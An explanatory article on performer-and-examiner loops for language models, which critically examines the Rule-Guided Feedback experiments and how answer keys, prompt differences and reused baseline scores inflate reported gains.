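# Performer and examiner language-model loops: how they work and whether they improve answers

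## What is a performer and examiner loop?

A performer and examiner loop is a method meant to improve the answers of language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots, by dividing the work between two roles. One model, the performer, proposes an answer. Another, the examiner, checks it against a list of written rules. If the answer fails, the examiner explains what is wrong without giving the right answer, and the performer tries again with that explanation added to its prompt, the text it receives as input. The loop ends when an answer passes or the attempts run out.

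Suppose the performer must write a poem with fourteen lines and the words "copper", "river" and "Tuesday". Its first draft has thirteen lines and leaves out "copper". The examiner fails the draft and writes that it is a line short and lacks a required word, but doesn't write the missing line itself. The performer fixes both problems in a second draft, and the examiner passes it. The role names come from *Rule-Guided Feedback*, by Diallo, Bikakis and colleagues (2025), who gave GPT-4 a stricter version of this task. Other papers call the performer a solver, generator or student, and the examiner a verifier, critic or teacher.

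The verdict is the examiner's pass-or-fail decision. Feedback is whatever the performer receives after a failed attempt, which can be just the word "wrong". The turn limit is the maximum number of attempts. Many test questions also come with a reference answer, the correct solution from an answer key. A school arithmetic problem usually has exactly one, but the poem has none because many different poems would satisfy the rules.

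### How an examiner goes wrong

An examiner makes a false acceptance when it passes a wrong answer, and the loop then ends with that answer. It makes a false rejection when it fails a right answer. The performer then revises an answer that was already correct, and the new version may be worse.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, combine the two errors in one number, verifier gain: the share of accepted answers that are right, minus the share the performer gets right alone. Say the performer is right on 60 questions out of 100, and the examiner rejects 10% of the right answers and accepts half of the wrong ones. It passes 54 right answers and 20 wrong ones, so about 73% of what it passes is right, a gain of 13 points. In general, if *p* is the performer's accuracy, *r* the false rejection rate and *a* the false acceptance rate, the share of accepted answers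 that are right is

*p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a*]

This exceeds *p* exactly when 1 − *r* is larger than *a*, that is, when the examiner is more likely to pass a right answer than a wrong one. This condition is easy to meet, but an examiner that passes everything does not meet it. The formula describes a performer that keeps drawing fresh answers until one passes. A loop with feedback and a turn limit behaves differently, so verifier gain is only a guide to whether such a loop will improve answers.

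For some tasks, an ordinary program makes neither error. Such a program is a sound checker, and *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) uses several. In the Game of 24, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to 24 from four given numbers, an algebra library calculates the expression's value. In graph colouring, where no two linked points of a network may share a colour, a short program checks every link. For planning puzzles, a validator follows the proposed actions in order and checks that each is legal and that the last one reaches the goal. In the poem task, a program can count the lines and search for the three words, but it can't settle whether the words sit naturally in the poem.

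### Is checking easier than solving?

People expected these loops to work because checking an answer often looks easier than finding one. The critical survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the simplest loops as based on the hypothesis that language models can recognise errors more easily than they can avoid them. Part of the case for this hypothesis comes from outside language-model research.

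The classic argument that checking can be easier than solving comes from the theory of computation. Colouring a large network with few colours, so that no two linked points match, can take an enormous search, but checking a finished colouring only requires looking at each link once. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that any checker can serve as a solver by testing candidates one after another, so the difference between the two is how much computation the search takes. (Whether a clever method can always avoid that search is the P versus NP question.) In creative work, the checker's judgment is approximate, so using it to choose among candidates raises the expected quality of the result but doesn't guarantee a correct one.

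Stechly and colleagues doubt that the argument applies to language models. They argue that if a model works mostly by approximate retrieval of what it has read, the complexity of the task should have little effect on how well it performs either job. In nearly all their tests, GPT-4 did worse when it checked its own answers than when it did not, largely because it rejected valid solutions. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, ask why a model that can correct its answer does not give the right one at the first attempt.

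Language models may be better at judging factual answers than at producing them, much as people can pick a name out of a list after failing to recall it. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) tested this by training eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tracking how well each model answered questions and judged proposed answers. The models consistently learned to judge answers before they could produce them, and their judging held up better when they were later trained on unrelated material. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed the same order on questions about real stock prices and basketball scores. However, when the open models were trained on a changed version of a fact, they gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as well, which is a weakness in an examiner.

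Raw scores can also overstate an examiner's skill. If nine proposed answers in ten are right, an examiner that accepts everything is 90% accurate, so Davidson and colleagues subtract that baseline when they measure a model's skill. The same caution applies to *Hard2Verify*, by Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025). Mathematical experts graded 1,860 steps in solutions that three leading models had written to olympiad-level problems, and each model then graded its own steps. On most problems, the models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly, which the researchers read as a sign that checking is easier than writing. But a model that accepted every step would score the same on both measures, even with no skill at checking. Many weaker models in the wider test did accept nearly every step. GPT-5, the best examiner there, did far better, judging 86.5% correctly when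 right and wrong steps were weighted equally, compared with 50% for coin-flipping.

So the hypothesis needs to be tested separately for each examiner and task. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* that the negative results concern specific models, prompts and tasks, and do not establish that language models can never correct themselves. The positive results should also be read as specific to the models, prompts and tasks tested.

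### Where the idea came from

Separate checking of models' answers is older than the loop. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), one model wrote 100 solutions to each problem and a specially trained verifier judged them, but the first model got no feedback and did not revise its solutions. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) compared how well models generate answers, tell good ones from bad, and write critiques of them.

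*Constitutional AI*, by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic, introduced written rules to the loop. A model answered a request, criticised its own answer against a principle drawn at random from a short list, and rewrote it. In one example, the model first recommended an app for breaking into a neighbour's wifi, then wrote a critique saying that this invades the neighbour's privacy, and advised against it in the revision. The model could repeat the cycle with other principles, and the final revisions became training data. The model did not give answers a pass or fail verdict, so it revised good answers too.

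Two papers from March 2023 used revision to improve answers without any training. In *Self-Refine*, by Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), one model drafts an answer, comments on it and rewrites it, for up to four rounds. Scores rose by about 20 points on average over seven tasks, but barely changed in mathematics. For 94% of its maths solutions, ChatGPT commented that everything looked good. It had solved only about 75% of the problems, so it must have approved most of its wrong answers.

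*Reflexion*, by Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), splits the examiner's job in two. An evaluator scores the attempt, and a language model then uses the score to write a lesson, which stays in memory for the next attempt. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the evaluator checked whether each answer exactly matched the answer key. The model that wrote the lessons had not seen the key, but it relied on a score that depended on the key.

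The word "examiner" appears in *LM vs LM*, by Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), which borrows from the cross-examination of witnesses. One model makes a claim, such as "the Greek god of marriage is Hera." The examiner, which has no reference answer, asks that model related questions for up to five turns, looking for a contradiction. When asked directly, the first model names Hymenaeus, so the examiner rejects the claim. The method caught over 70% of false claims, and more than 80% of the claims it rejected were false. It does not produce a revised answer.

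Parallel work casts the two models as teacher and student. In *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?* (Saha, Hase and Bansal, 2023), the teacher gives the student an explanation to use in answering. In *TPD* (2024), the teacher studies the student's mistakes on practice questions and writes a list of principles for later use. Diallo and colleagues keep the teacher in the conversation, where it checks each new answer against rules set in advance.

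### Four choices that separate one loop from another

These designs share much of their vocabulary but differ, most importantly in what the examiner can see, whether one model plays both roles, how detailed the feedback is, and what determines when the loop stops.

An answer-holding examiner has the reference answer in its prompt and is told not to reveal it. A rules-only examiner gets the question, the rules and the proposed answer, and must judge the answer from those. Other examiners receive the output of a program, which may be a sound checker or a less complete check, such as a few software tests. Kamoi and colleagues call loops that depend on reference answers unrealistic because a user with a real question has no answer key. They also warn about unequal access to information. If only the examiner can use a search engine, an improvement may come from the search results, and the performer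 might have done as well with the search engine from the start.

One model can play both roles, with a different prompt for each. This setup is common and cheap to run, but the model may favor the kind of answer it tends to produce. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models and found that gains were smallest when models checked their own answers and larger when the examiner came from a different model family.

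Feedback can simply say that an answer is wrong, name the rule it broke, or explain the mistake in full. Madaan and colleagues ask for comments that are specific and suggest an action. In their example, a program adds up the numbers from 1 to *n* one at a time, and the comment identifies the loop as the problem and recommends the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2. This advice is useful, but it nearly gives away the solution. When the examiner has the reference answer, detailed feedback therefore risks leakage, meaning that information about that answer reaches the performer. Saha and colleagues guarded against this on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, by passing on only the first step of the teacher's explanation.

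The examiner or the performer can end the loop, or it can end after a fixed number of rounds or on the result of an outside check, such as a program or an answer key.

| Work | What the examiner can see | Same model in both roles? | Feedback | What ends the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Written principles | Yes | Written critique | End of a series of revisions; no verdict |
| Madaan and colleagues | The task and the drafts | Yes | Specific suggestions | A stop signal in the feedback, or four rounds |
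| Shinn and colleagues, on HotpotQA | The answer key, by exact match | No; a program grades | Written lesson based on pass or fail | A match with the key, or three failures in a row |
| Cohen and colleagues | The claim and the replies to questions | Either | None; questions only | No further questions, or five turns |
| Diallo and colleagues | Rules, plus the reference answer in four of five tasks | Yes | Broken rules and an explanation | A pass, or five turns |

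The examiner's access to information matters most when interpreting the evidence, because an answer key can raise scores even when the feedback doesn't reveal anything about the answer. Huang and colleagues first repeated earlier experiments in which a model reviewed its own answers and the loop stopped as soon as an answer matched the key. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K, and from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. They then removed the key and let the model decide whether to keep each answer. After two rounds, its accuracy was 74.7% on GSM8K and 41.8% on CommonSenseQA, both lower than without review.

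The same mechanism applies to models newer than GPT-3.5. If the loop stops as soon as an answer matches the answer key, right answers are never revised and wrong ones get another try, so accuracy cannot fall. Accuracy is even easier to raise on multiple-choice questions. Stechly and colleagues point out that a performer that never repeats an answer will solve a question with *n* options after at most *n* − 1 rejections, whatever explanation the examiner gives.

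## How does such a loop run, turn by turn?

In Rule-Guided Feedback, a language model first writes nine or ten rules from a short description of a task, such as writing a sonnet. The same rules apply to every question of that kind. The performer receives a question and the rules, and either proposes an answer or asks a clarifying question. In one of the five tasks that Diallo and colleagues tried, a program then checks the answer. The examiner reads the rules, the conversation so far and any report from the program, and replies with "Valid Solution" or "Invalid Solution". If the answer fails, the examiner must also name the broken rule and explain the mistake.

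In outline:

```
rules   = list written by a model from the task description
history = empty

repeat for up to 5 turns:
    if no question turns are left:
        add an instruction to answer now
    reply  = performer(question, rules, history)
    report = program(reply)               [sonnets only]
    review = examiner(question, rules, history, reply, report,
                      reference answer)   [all tasks but sonnets]
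    if review contains "Valid Solution":
        stop and return reply
    add reply and review to history

stop without an accepted answer
```

GPT-4 acts as both performer and examiner, with a different prompt for each role. Diallo and colleagues chose five turns because extra turns helped little on most tasks. A clarifying question takes up a turn, so a performer that asks one has four turns left for answers. For three of the tasks, the rules allow only one clarifying question, which can't simply repeat the original problem.

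The researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choices, to 0. In principle, the model then gives the same output for the same input, although *Meta-Prompting* (Suzgun and Kalai, 2024) found that GPT-4 still varied its replies at this setting. A second attempt in the loop therefore differs from the first mainly because the prompt now includes the failed answer and the examiner's reply.

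When the turns for questions run out, the performer gets an extra instruction. In the chess version, it must "guess what the answer is exactly from now on" and begin with "The answer is". This wording closely resembles a prompt in *Uncertainty of Thoughts* (2024), which had language models play twenty questions. One model is given the name of an object and must never state it. Another asks yes-or-no questions and gets a reminder to start guessing from the fourteenth question on. In a medical version with five questions, the reminder comes at the third.

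In twenty questions, the guesser starts with almost no information, and each answer supplies a fact that only the other model had. In one printed game, the guesser learns that the object is tangible, is not alive and is not a household item, and reaches "glass micropipette" on its eighth question. A chess puzzle or a school maths problem, by contrast, already contains everything needed to solve it. A clarifying question can clear up a misunderstanding, but the examiner's only extra information is the reference answer, which it is not supposed to reveal.

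### A chess puzzle in four turns

In the chess task, the performer reads the moves of a game and must find the next one, which delivers checkmate. The task comes from BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests for language models. The original has 3,500 games, according to the description quoted in the *Dataset Card for BIG-Bench Checkmate In One Move (Images)*, and Diallo and colleagues used 250. The performer gets no picture of the board. In one game from the test, reproduced in the programming tutorial *How to use the chess library* (2025), a player would have to follow 61 individual moves to find the rook move that ends it. The performer's prompt therefore includes an instruction to write down where every piece stands before choosing a move.

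Diallo and colleagues print a four-turn dialogue. The performer first proposes Nf6, a knight move to the square f6, and the examiner rejects it. This rules out Nf6, since the performer's prompt forbids repeating wrong moves, but every other legal move remains open. The performer's next turn is a clarifying question. The examiner may answer it but may not name the mating move, so the exchange can restate the goal or the rules without adding a new fact about the position.

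In the third turn the performer tries Qxd7, capturing a piece on d7 with the queen. The examiner rejects this second candidate too. The performer then tries Qxe7, a queen capture on the neighbouring square, and the examiner accepts it.

Qxd7 fails because no other piece protects the queen on d7, so the king can capture it. The printed feedback doesn't include this, although it is the most useful thing a chess coach could have pointed out, since it would send the performer looking for a square where the king can't take the queen. The performer may have worked this out for itself, or it may have tried another queen capture because the first one had failed. The dialogue fits either explanation.

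The example shows that a correct verdict can come with a poor explanation. The examiner can reject Qxd7 by comparing it with the move in its prompt, which takes no knowledge of chess. To explain the rejection, it has to reconstruct the position from the move list, which the performer had just got wrong. The reference answer doesn't help much, because it gives only the right move and doesn't explain why the others fail.

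A program could have supplied the missing reason. A standard chess library, such as the one in the tutorial, can replay a game, test whether a proposed move is legal and gives checkmate, and list the king's escapes if it does not. Such a program would be a sound checker in the sense used above. If a position allowed two mating moves, it would accept either, whereas an examiner comparing answers with a single reference move might reject one. Diallo and colleagues used a checking program only for sonnets.

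The examiner still wrote at length. In chess dialogues that reached the turn limit, its output averaged 386 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), against 81 for the performer. The performer's average leaves little room for the full list of pieces required in the prompt. In sonnet writing, the performer wrote more, averaging 122 tokens to the examiner's 85. A sonnet takes more than a hundred tokens, so these figures appear to be averages per reply, and a five-turn dialogue would use several times as many.

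### What the examiner sees

The abstract of Diallo and colleagues' paper describes an examiner that evaluates each answer against "task-specific rules" and gives guidance instead of direct answers. The abstract does not mention a reference answer, but for four of the five tasks, the prompts in the appendix have a slot for one, usually followed by an instruction to keep it secret. In the chess prompt, for example, the correct move is followed by "Do not mention it in your dialog with the Performer."

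In every task the examiner also sees the rules, the performer's latest reply and the earlier turns. The rest depends on the task:

| Task | Question material | Reference answer | Program's report | What the examiner must not do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkmate in One | The moves of a game | Yes, the mating move | No | Mention or suggest the correct move |
| Penguins in a Table | A small table of penguins and a question about it | Yes | No | Give the correct answer |
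| Sonnet writing | Words that the poem must contain | No | Yes, on rhyme and syllables | Rewrite the sonnet |
| GSM8K | A school maths problem | Yes, in two places | No | Reveal or suggest the solution |
| StrategyQA | A yes-or-no question | Yes, in two places, labelled as a strategy | No | Disclose or suggest the answer |

In four tasks, then, Rule-Guided Feedback uses an answer-holding examiner. Only the sonnet task resembles a request from an ordinary user.

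Suzgun and Kalai devised the sonnet task, which requires a poem that contains three given words and follows the rhyme scheme ABAB CDCD EFEF GG, where lines with the same letter rhyme. Diallo and colleagues found that GPT-4 could not reliably judge rhymes or count syllables, so they wrote a program to do both. The program looks up words in a pronouncing dictionary from Carnegie Mellon University and uses two other libraries to count syllables and split words. A line passes the syllable test if at least one accepted pronunciation gives it 10 or 11 syllables.

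In the printed sonnet dialogue, the required words are "attacks", "incredible" and "reduction". After the first draft, the program reports only that the solution is not correct, without identifying a line or a rule. The examiner has to find the fault itself, a task GPT-4 did badly enough that a program was needed. It points to the fourth line, which ends in "war" and should rhyme with "awe". It adds that "war" disrupts the scheme by rhyming with later words such as "roar" and "before". The performer changes "the claws of war" to "the jaws of law" and keeps the other thirteen lines, and the examiner passes the poem.

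The accepted poem still breaks the rules, although the loop appears to have worked as intended. Its twelfth line, "That we shall rise, stronger than we swore", has nine syllables, and the minimum is ten. That line was already in the first draft and may have been part of the reason the program rejected that draft. The poem also uses the same rhyme sound for two pairs that should differ, "roar" and "deplore" in the second group of four lines and "before" and "swore" in the third. The examiner had earlier objected to this kind of overlap involving the word "war".

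In the described procedure, the program checks every draft before the examiner does. The dialogue includes no program report on the second draft, which would have failed a correct syllable count. The examiner wrongly accepted that draft, in an example chosen to illustrate the method.

One possible cause is that the examiner reads the whole conversation, including its own earlier criticism. If it mainly checks whether the performer has fixed the line it criticized, it can miss faults elsewhere. Suzgun and Kalai designed their method to avoid this. A central model consults other copies of itself as "experts", and each copy sees only the instructions the central model writes for it. They argue that these "fresh eyes" make a model less likely to stick to an earlier mistake. But a fresh reviewer can lack information it needs, whereas the examiner in Rule-Guided Feedback can check whether the performer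 has acted on its advice. A single dialogue isn't enough to show whether this drawback outweighs the benefit.

### Which rules can an examiner check?

The sonnet list comes closest to a checklist. It requires exactly 14 lines, the fixed rhyme scheme, all the given words and 10 or 11 syllables per line. Someone who had never written a poem could check these requirements, and any failure makes clear what to fix. Other requirements on the list take judgment, such as that each line contribute to the theme and that the given words appear "naturally, without forcing them into the lines".

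The chess rules are just as exact but harder to apply, because the examiner must first work out from the move list where the pieces stand. The move must be legal, give immediate checkmate and not leave the player's own king in check. Two other chess rules require the given moves to use standard notation and form a valid game. The penguin list similarly requires the table to have a header row and the questions to be answerable from the table alone. The performer can't affect whether these last four requirements are met, because they depend on whoever wrote the test.

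The GSM8K list is mostly advice a teacher might give before an exam, such as breaking the problem into steps, extracting the relevant numbers, calculating accurately and checking that the result is reasonable. One entry, drawing a diagram, is marked optional, so no answer can violate it. Such advice might help the performer, but it gives an examiner little to test. An examiner can check whether a calculation is accurate only by redoing it, and if it can do that reliably, it doesn't need the rule.

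Most of the StrategyQA rules refer to material that the performer does not appear to receive. StrategyQA is a set of yes-or-no questions whose wording doesn't reveal the steps needed to answer them. Ai2, the research institute that hosts it, gives the example "Can sunlight travel to the deepest part of the Black Sea?" The training data stores several things alongside each question:

- facts from the question writer, here that the sea is 2,212 metres deep at most and that sunlight does not penetrate below 1,000 metres;
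- a breakdown of the problem into smaller questions;
- Wikipedia paragraphs that support the steps.

Seven of the ten rules mention the evidence or the facts. For example, the performer must indicate which evidence paragraphs are most relevant, justify the answer with the question writer's facts, and base its stated confidence on the strength of the evidence. But its prompt has slots only for the question and the rules. Diallo and colleagues list 2,290 questions, the size of the training set for which Ai2 provides facts and evidence, so the material existed. With this prompt, a performer could follow the rule about relevant paragraphs only by inventing them.

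The instructions for StrategyQA contain another mismatch. At first, the performer must begin its answer with "The answer is", followed by yes or no. After the question turns run out, it must begin with "The proposed strategy is", which isn't a natural way to start a yes-or-no answer.

The printed dialogues for GSM8K and StrategyQA suggest that the rules had little influence on the verdict. In the maths example, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, she uses seven, and she sells the rest for $2 each. The performer's entire printed reply is "$18". This is correct, but the rules require a structured solution with all intermediate steps. The examiner passes it and praises the performer for using the right sequence of operations and extracting the relevant information, though the reply shows neither.

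In the StrategyQA example, the question is whether the square of hydrogen's atomic number exceeds the number of Spice Girls. The performer answers no in a single sentence, without reasoning, evidence or the required statement of confidence. The examiner supplies the missing reasoning (hydrogen's atomic number is 1, its square is 1, and there were five Spice Girls), then credits the performer with stating those steps explicitly.

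The prompts help to explain this. In both tasks, they require the examiner to reply "Valid Solution" if the answer is correct, and they mention the rules only in the instruction for explaining what is wrong. They give no clear instruction for a correct answer that breaks a rule, and in both examples the examiner accepted such an answer. The wording for sonnets is almost the same, but there "correct" can only mean that the poem follows the rules, because the examiner has nothing else to compare it with.

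## How much did accuracy rise in the Rule-Guided Feedback experiments?

GPT-4 scored 22 to 42 percentage points higher in the Rule-Guided Feedback loop than with a plain question, and the loop also beat the four other prompting methods that Diallo and colleagues compared. Much of that gain probably did not come from the examiner, because the loop and the comparison methods ran under different conditions.

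The five test sets contain 149 penguin questions, 250 chess puzzles, 250 sonnet requests, 1,319 GSM8K problems and 2,290 StrategyQA questions. A typical penguin question lists the ages, heights and weights of four penguins and asks which is the second youngest. For chess and penguins, an answer counts as right if it exactly matches the answer key, even if the performer broke other rules. A sonnet counts as right if it has 14 lines and the correct rhyme scheme and metre.

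Diallo and colleagues compared the loop with five ways of prompting GPT-4:

- Direct prompting asks the question with no examples or extra guidance.
- Step-by-step prompting adds the sentence "Let's think step by step."
- Expert prompting first tells the model that it is, for example, a chess grandmaster.
- Meta-prompting is the method of Suzgun and Kalai, in which a central model consults copies of itself.
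- Tree of Thoughts, from *Tree of Thoughts* (2023), has the model propose several lines of reasoning, judge them and continue with the most promising.

The table gives the percentage of right answers. The loop's scores are averages over three runs.

| Task | Direct prompting | Best comparison method | Loop | Gain over direct | Lead over best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkmate in One | 36.4 | 57.2 (meta-prompting) | 62.6 | 26.2 | 5.4 |
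| Penguins in a Table | 71.1 | 88.6 (meta-prompting) | 97.1 | 26.0 | 8.5 |
| Sonnet writing | 62.0 | 79.6 (meta-prompting) | 89.4 | 27.4 | 9.8 |
| GSM8K | 51.0 | 90.1 (Tree of Thoughts) | 93.1 | 42.1 | 3.0 |
| StrategyQA | 73.0 | 83.4 (Tree of Thoughts) | 94.9 | 21.9 | 11.5 |

In their conclusion, Diallo and colleagues report average gains of 26.5% over direct prompting and 7.9% over the best alternative. These are percentage points, averaged over only the first three tasks in the table. Over all five tasks, the averages are 28.7 and 7.6 points, so leaving out the other two changed the averages only slightly.

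### Which parts of the loop mattered?

Diallo and colleagues also changed or removed parts of the loop to see how much each contributed. In the most informative of these tests, they compared limits of one, three and five turns with no limit. Most successful answers came within three turns. A limit of five gave a 13% improvement over a single turn, and turns beyond the fifth added less than 1%.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much the revisions contributed. If the 13% means percentage points and applies to all five tasks, and a single turn means one answer with no revision, the loop would have averaged about 74% with one turn, compared with 87.4% for the full loop. Direct prompting averaged 58.7%, so nearly 16 points of the full loop's 28.7-point gain would have come before any revision. If the 13% is a relative improvement instead, that figure is nearly 19 points. Either way,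 the loop with one turn would have scored below the best comparison methods, which averaged 79.8%.

On chess, by contrast, accuracy improved by 22% between one turn and three. If that also means percentage points, the one-turn score was about 41% at most, not far above the 36.4% for direct prompting. Nearly all of the gain on chess would then come from further attempts, made with an examiner that had the mating move in its prompt. The dialogue lengths also suggest that further attempts mattered more on chess. Successful chess dialogues took 2.3 exchanges on average, while successful penguin dialogues took 0.4. An average of 0.4 is possible only if a correct first answer counts as zero exchanges, so the performer got most of those penguin questions right on its first attempt.

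Accuracy fell by about 15% on average when the performer could not ask clarifying questions, and it fell most in chess. This is surprising because a question uses up a turn and can't add any facts to a chess puzzle. Diallo and colleagues suggest that questions clear up ambiguities early, before one error leads to others. An examiner that has the answer may also give hints when it replies.

The printed penguin dialogue is weak evidence that asking questions helps the performer. Asked for the second youngest of four penguins, the performer first names Vincent, who is the oldest. It then asks how to put the ages in order, and the examiner tells it to list them from smallest to largest, which is enough to find the answer. The performer next answers Gwen, the third youngest. The examiner rejects this too, cites two rules by number and repeats that the ages need comparing. The performer then correctly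 names Louis, but only two of the four names are left by then.

The third test removed the program that checks answers. Without it, the accuracy of the examiner's verdicts fell by 8.5%, and the examiner missed 12% more rule violations. These figures measure the examiner's performance, so they don't show how many final answers became wrong. It is also unclear what exactly the researchers removed. They describe the missing part as a list of explicit rule violations and report the effect as an average "across tasks", but they used the program only for sonnets, where its printed report names no broken rule.

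Diallo and colleagues name two weaknesses of their method. The performer sometimes sticks to an answer after the examiner has rejected it, even though the earlier turns are in its prompt. The examiner sometimes misunderstands what is wrong with an answer or which rule it breaks, so its feedback helps little. They present the program check as a remedy for both, but it can only help where such a program exists.

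The StrategyQA score suggests that these failures were not rare. The questions are yes-or-no, so one correct rejection should leave the performer with only the right answer. The loop still got 5.1% of the questions wrong, or about 117 of 2,290. In most of those cases, either the examiner must have given a wrong verdict or the performer must have failed to switch its answer.

### Were the comparisons fair?

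Direct prompting, as Diallo and colleagues describe it, does not include the rules, whereas the performer in the loop gets them along with other task-specific instructions. The difference between the two scores therefore combines the effect of a fuller prompt with the effect of an examiner. To separate them, the researchers would have needed to test a performer that had the rules but no examiner. This matters because, in an earlier experiment on another writing task, Huang and colleagues got better results by moving the instructions from the feedback into the first prompt than by revising.

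In an appendix table of token counts, the row labelled "w/o Examiner", which sounds like the missing test, contains 36.4, 71.1 and 62.0, exactly the accuracies for direct prompting. The last number can't be a token count, because a sonnet takes more than 62 tokens. The next row, for the loop without clarifying questions, contains 41.4, 81.7 and 97.1. The first two would make sense as accuracies, because they are below the full loop's scores on chess and penguins. The third would mean that sonnets improved when the performer could not ask questions, and it is identical to the full loop's score on penguins.

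The rest of the table is also an unreliable guide to token use. It lists an average of 14.3 tokens for meta-prompting on the penguin questions, about one sentence, although that method has several copies of a model write to each other. The figure may cover only the final answer. Under the procedure, a five-turn dialogue requires ten replies from GPT-4, five in each role, compared with one for direct prompting.

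The largest gain, 42.1 points on GSM8K, depends on an unusually low starting score. Direct prompting scored 51.0%, and the loop scored 93.1%. In 2023, Huang and colleagues got 95.5% from GPT-4 with what they call standard prompting, on a random sample of 200 GSM8K problems. That is higher than the loop's score, but the sample is small enough that the two methods could be equally accurate.

The gap probably comes from whether the model can write out its working. *Tree of Thoughts* also reports 51% for GPT-4 on GSM8K, using a direct prompt that asks only for an answer in the form "the answer is n", so GPT-4 has to do several steps of arithmetic without writing them down. When the researchers asked for a strategy first, the score rose to 86%. Diallo and colleagues' results follow the same pattern, with 86.2% for step-by-step prompting. Adding one sentence to the prompt therefore accounts for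 35 of the 42 points, and the loop adds the other 7.

Some of the comparison scores almost certainly come from older experiments. For chess and sonnets, the scores for direct, step-by-step, expert and meta-prompting exactly match those that Suzgun and Kalai published in January 2024. GPT-4 varies its replies even at temperature 0, so a new run would be very unlikely to match all eight scores. Diallo and colleagues do not mention reusing the earlier scores.

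Diallo and colleagues describe a version of expert prompting that writes a new expert identity for each question. Suzgun and Kalai tested that version on chess and got 33.2%. The 39.6% that Diallo and colleagues report is Suzgun and Kalai's score for a different version, which uses one fixed, generic description of an expert.

Reusing published scores is common and saves money, but it introduces other differences into the comparison. Suzgun and Kalai used gpt-4-32k, while Diallo and colleagues specify only "GPT-4" and published more than a year later, so a different version of the model could explain part of the loop's lead. Sonnets may also have been scored differently. Suzgun and Kalai describe a test of the rhyme scheme and the three required words, while Diallo and colleagues also list metre, which should make their test harder to pass. However, while revising, their performer had help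 from a program that checked rhyme and syllables, both of which the final score measures. Meta-prompting's 79.6% on sonnets also comes from a version that could write and run code, and it scored 77.6% without.

The scores for Tree of Thoughts have a similar problem. On GSM8K and StrategyQA, the loop paper's figures for direct prompting, step-by-step prompting and Tree of Thoughts are all within half a point of those in *Tree of Thoughts*, which come from only 100 questions per task. That might be a coincidence, since the numbers are not all identical. But the Tree of Thoughts prompt that Diallo and colleagues print is much simpler than the original method. It asks the model to imagine three experts who each write down one step of their thinking, share it and leave if they notice a mistake. In the original experiments on these two tasks, GPT-4 wrote five strategies, voted for the best, wrote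 five solutions based on it and voted again. If the chess, penguin and sonnet scores come from the simpler prompt, they are weak evidence of how the original method would have done.

### Could the lead be chance?

On chess, the loop's lead over meta-prompting is small enough to be chance. The standard error measures how much a difference between two scores would typically vary from one random sample of puzzles to another. Treating the two sets of 250 results as independent samples, it is

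√(0.626 × 0.374 / 250 + 0.572 × 0.428 / 250) ≈ 0.044

or 4.4 percentage points. The lead of 5.4 points is therefore about 1.2 standard errors. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large in one direction or the other would turn up about one time in five. Averaging the loop's score over three runs smooths out variation in GPT-4's replies, but it doesn't make the set of puzzles any larger. If both methods faced the same 250 puzzles, comparing them puzzle by puzzle could give a more precise answer.

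By the same calculation, the leads on penguins and sonnets are each about three standard errors, which chance would rarely produce. The lead on GSM8K is 2.8 standard errors if both scores cover all 1,319 problems, but about one if the Tree of Thoughts score covers only 100. The lead on StrategyQA is at least three standard errors on either assumption. StrategyQA is also the task where extra reasoning should help least, because *Tree of Thoughts* attributes GPT-4's errors there mainly to missing knowledge, and the performer gets no new facts unless the examiner supplies them.

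The gains over direct prompting are far too large to be due to chance on all five tasks, but standard errors don't account for differences in prompt, model version or scoring method. Removing those differences would require rerunning all six methods on one version of GPT-4, with the rules in every prompt. No replication on these five tasks appears to have been published by December 2026.

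## How much of the gain comes from the examiner knowing the answer?

When a question has only a few possible answers, the loop's entire gain from further attempts could come from the examiner knowing the reference answer. The performer can reach the right answer by eliminating the wrong ones, even if it learns nothing from the explanations.

### What a truthful rejection gives away

Suppose a question has *k* possible answers, and the performer picks the right one first time with probability *p*. If its first answer is wrong, the right one is among the other *k* − 1. A performer that guesses among those at random, never repeats itself and gets *n* attempts in total can try *n* − 1 of them. Its chance of finding the right one is then (*n* − 1)/(*k* − 1), or 1 if it has enough attempts to try them all. Its overall chance of success is

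*p* + (1 − *p*) × min(1, (*n* − 1)/(*k* − 1))

For example, a performer that gets 60% of four-option questions right on the first attempt would reach about 87% in three attempts, with no feedback beyond the word "wrong". A yes-or-no question has *k* = 2, so a single "Invalid Solution" reveals the correct answer and the formula gives 100% for any *p*. A real performer may do better than the formula if its second choice is better than random, or worse if it repeats rejected answers.

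In the penguin dialogue from Diallo and colleagues, the performer answered Vincent, then Gwen, then Louis, who was the correct answer. Three different guesses made at random among the four penguins would include the right one three times in four. The three answers are also in descending order of age, at 9, 8 and 7. The performer may have finally sorted the list correctly, or it may have moved on to the next penguin each time. The examiner's first reply doesn't show which happened, since it mostly tells the performer to compare the ages again and never mentions that Vincent is the oldest.

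The loop's largest lead over the best comparison method, 11.5 points, came on StrategyQA, where every question has two possible answers. None of the comparison methods were told whether their answers were right. If they had been, any of them would have reached 100% by switching each wrong answer to the other option, including direct prompting, which scored 73.0%. The lead is therefore poor evidence that the rules or the explanations helped.

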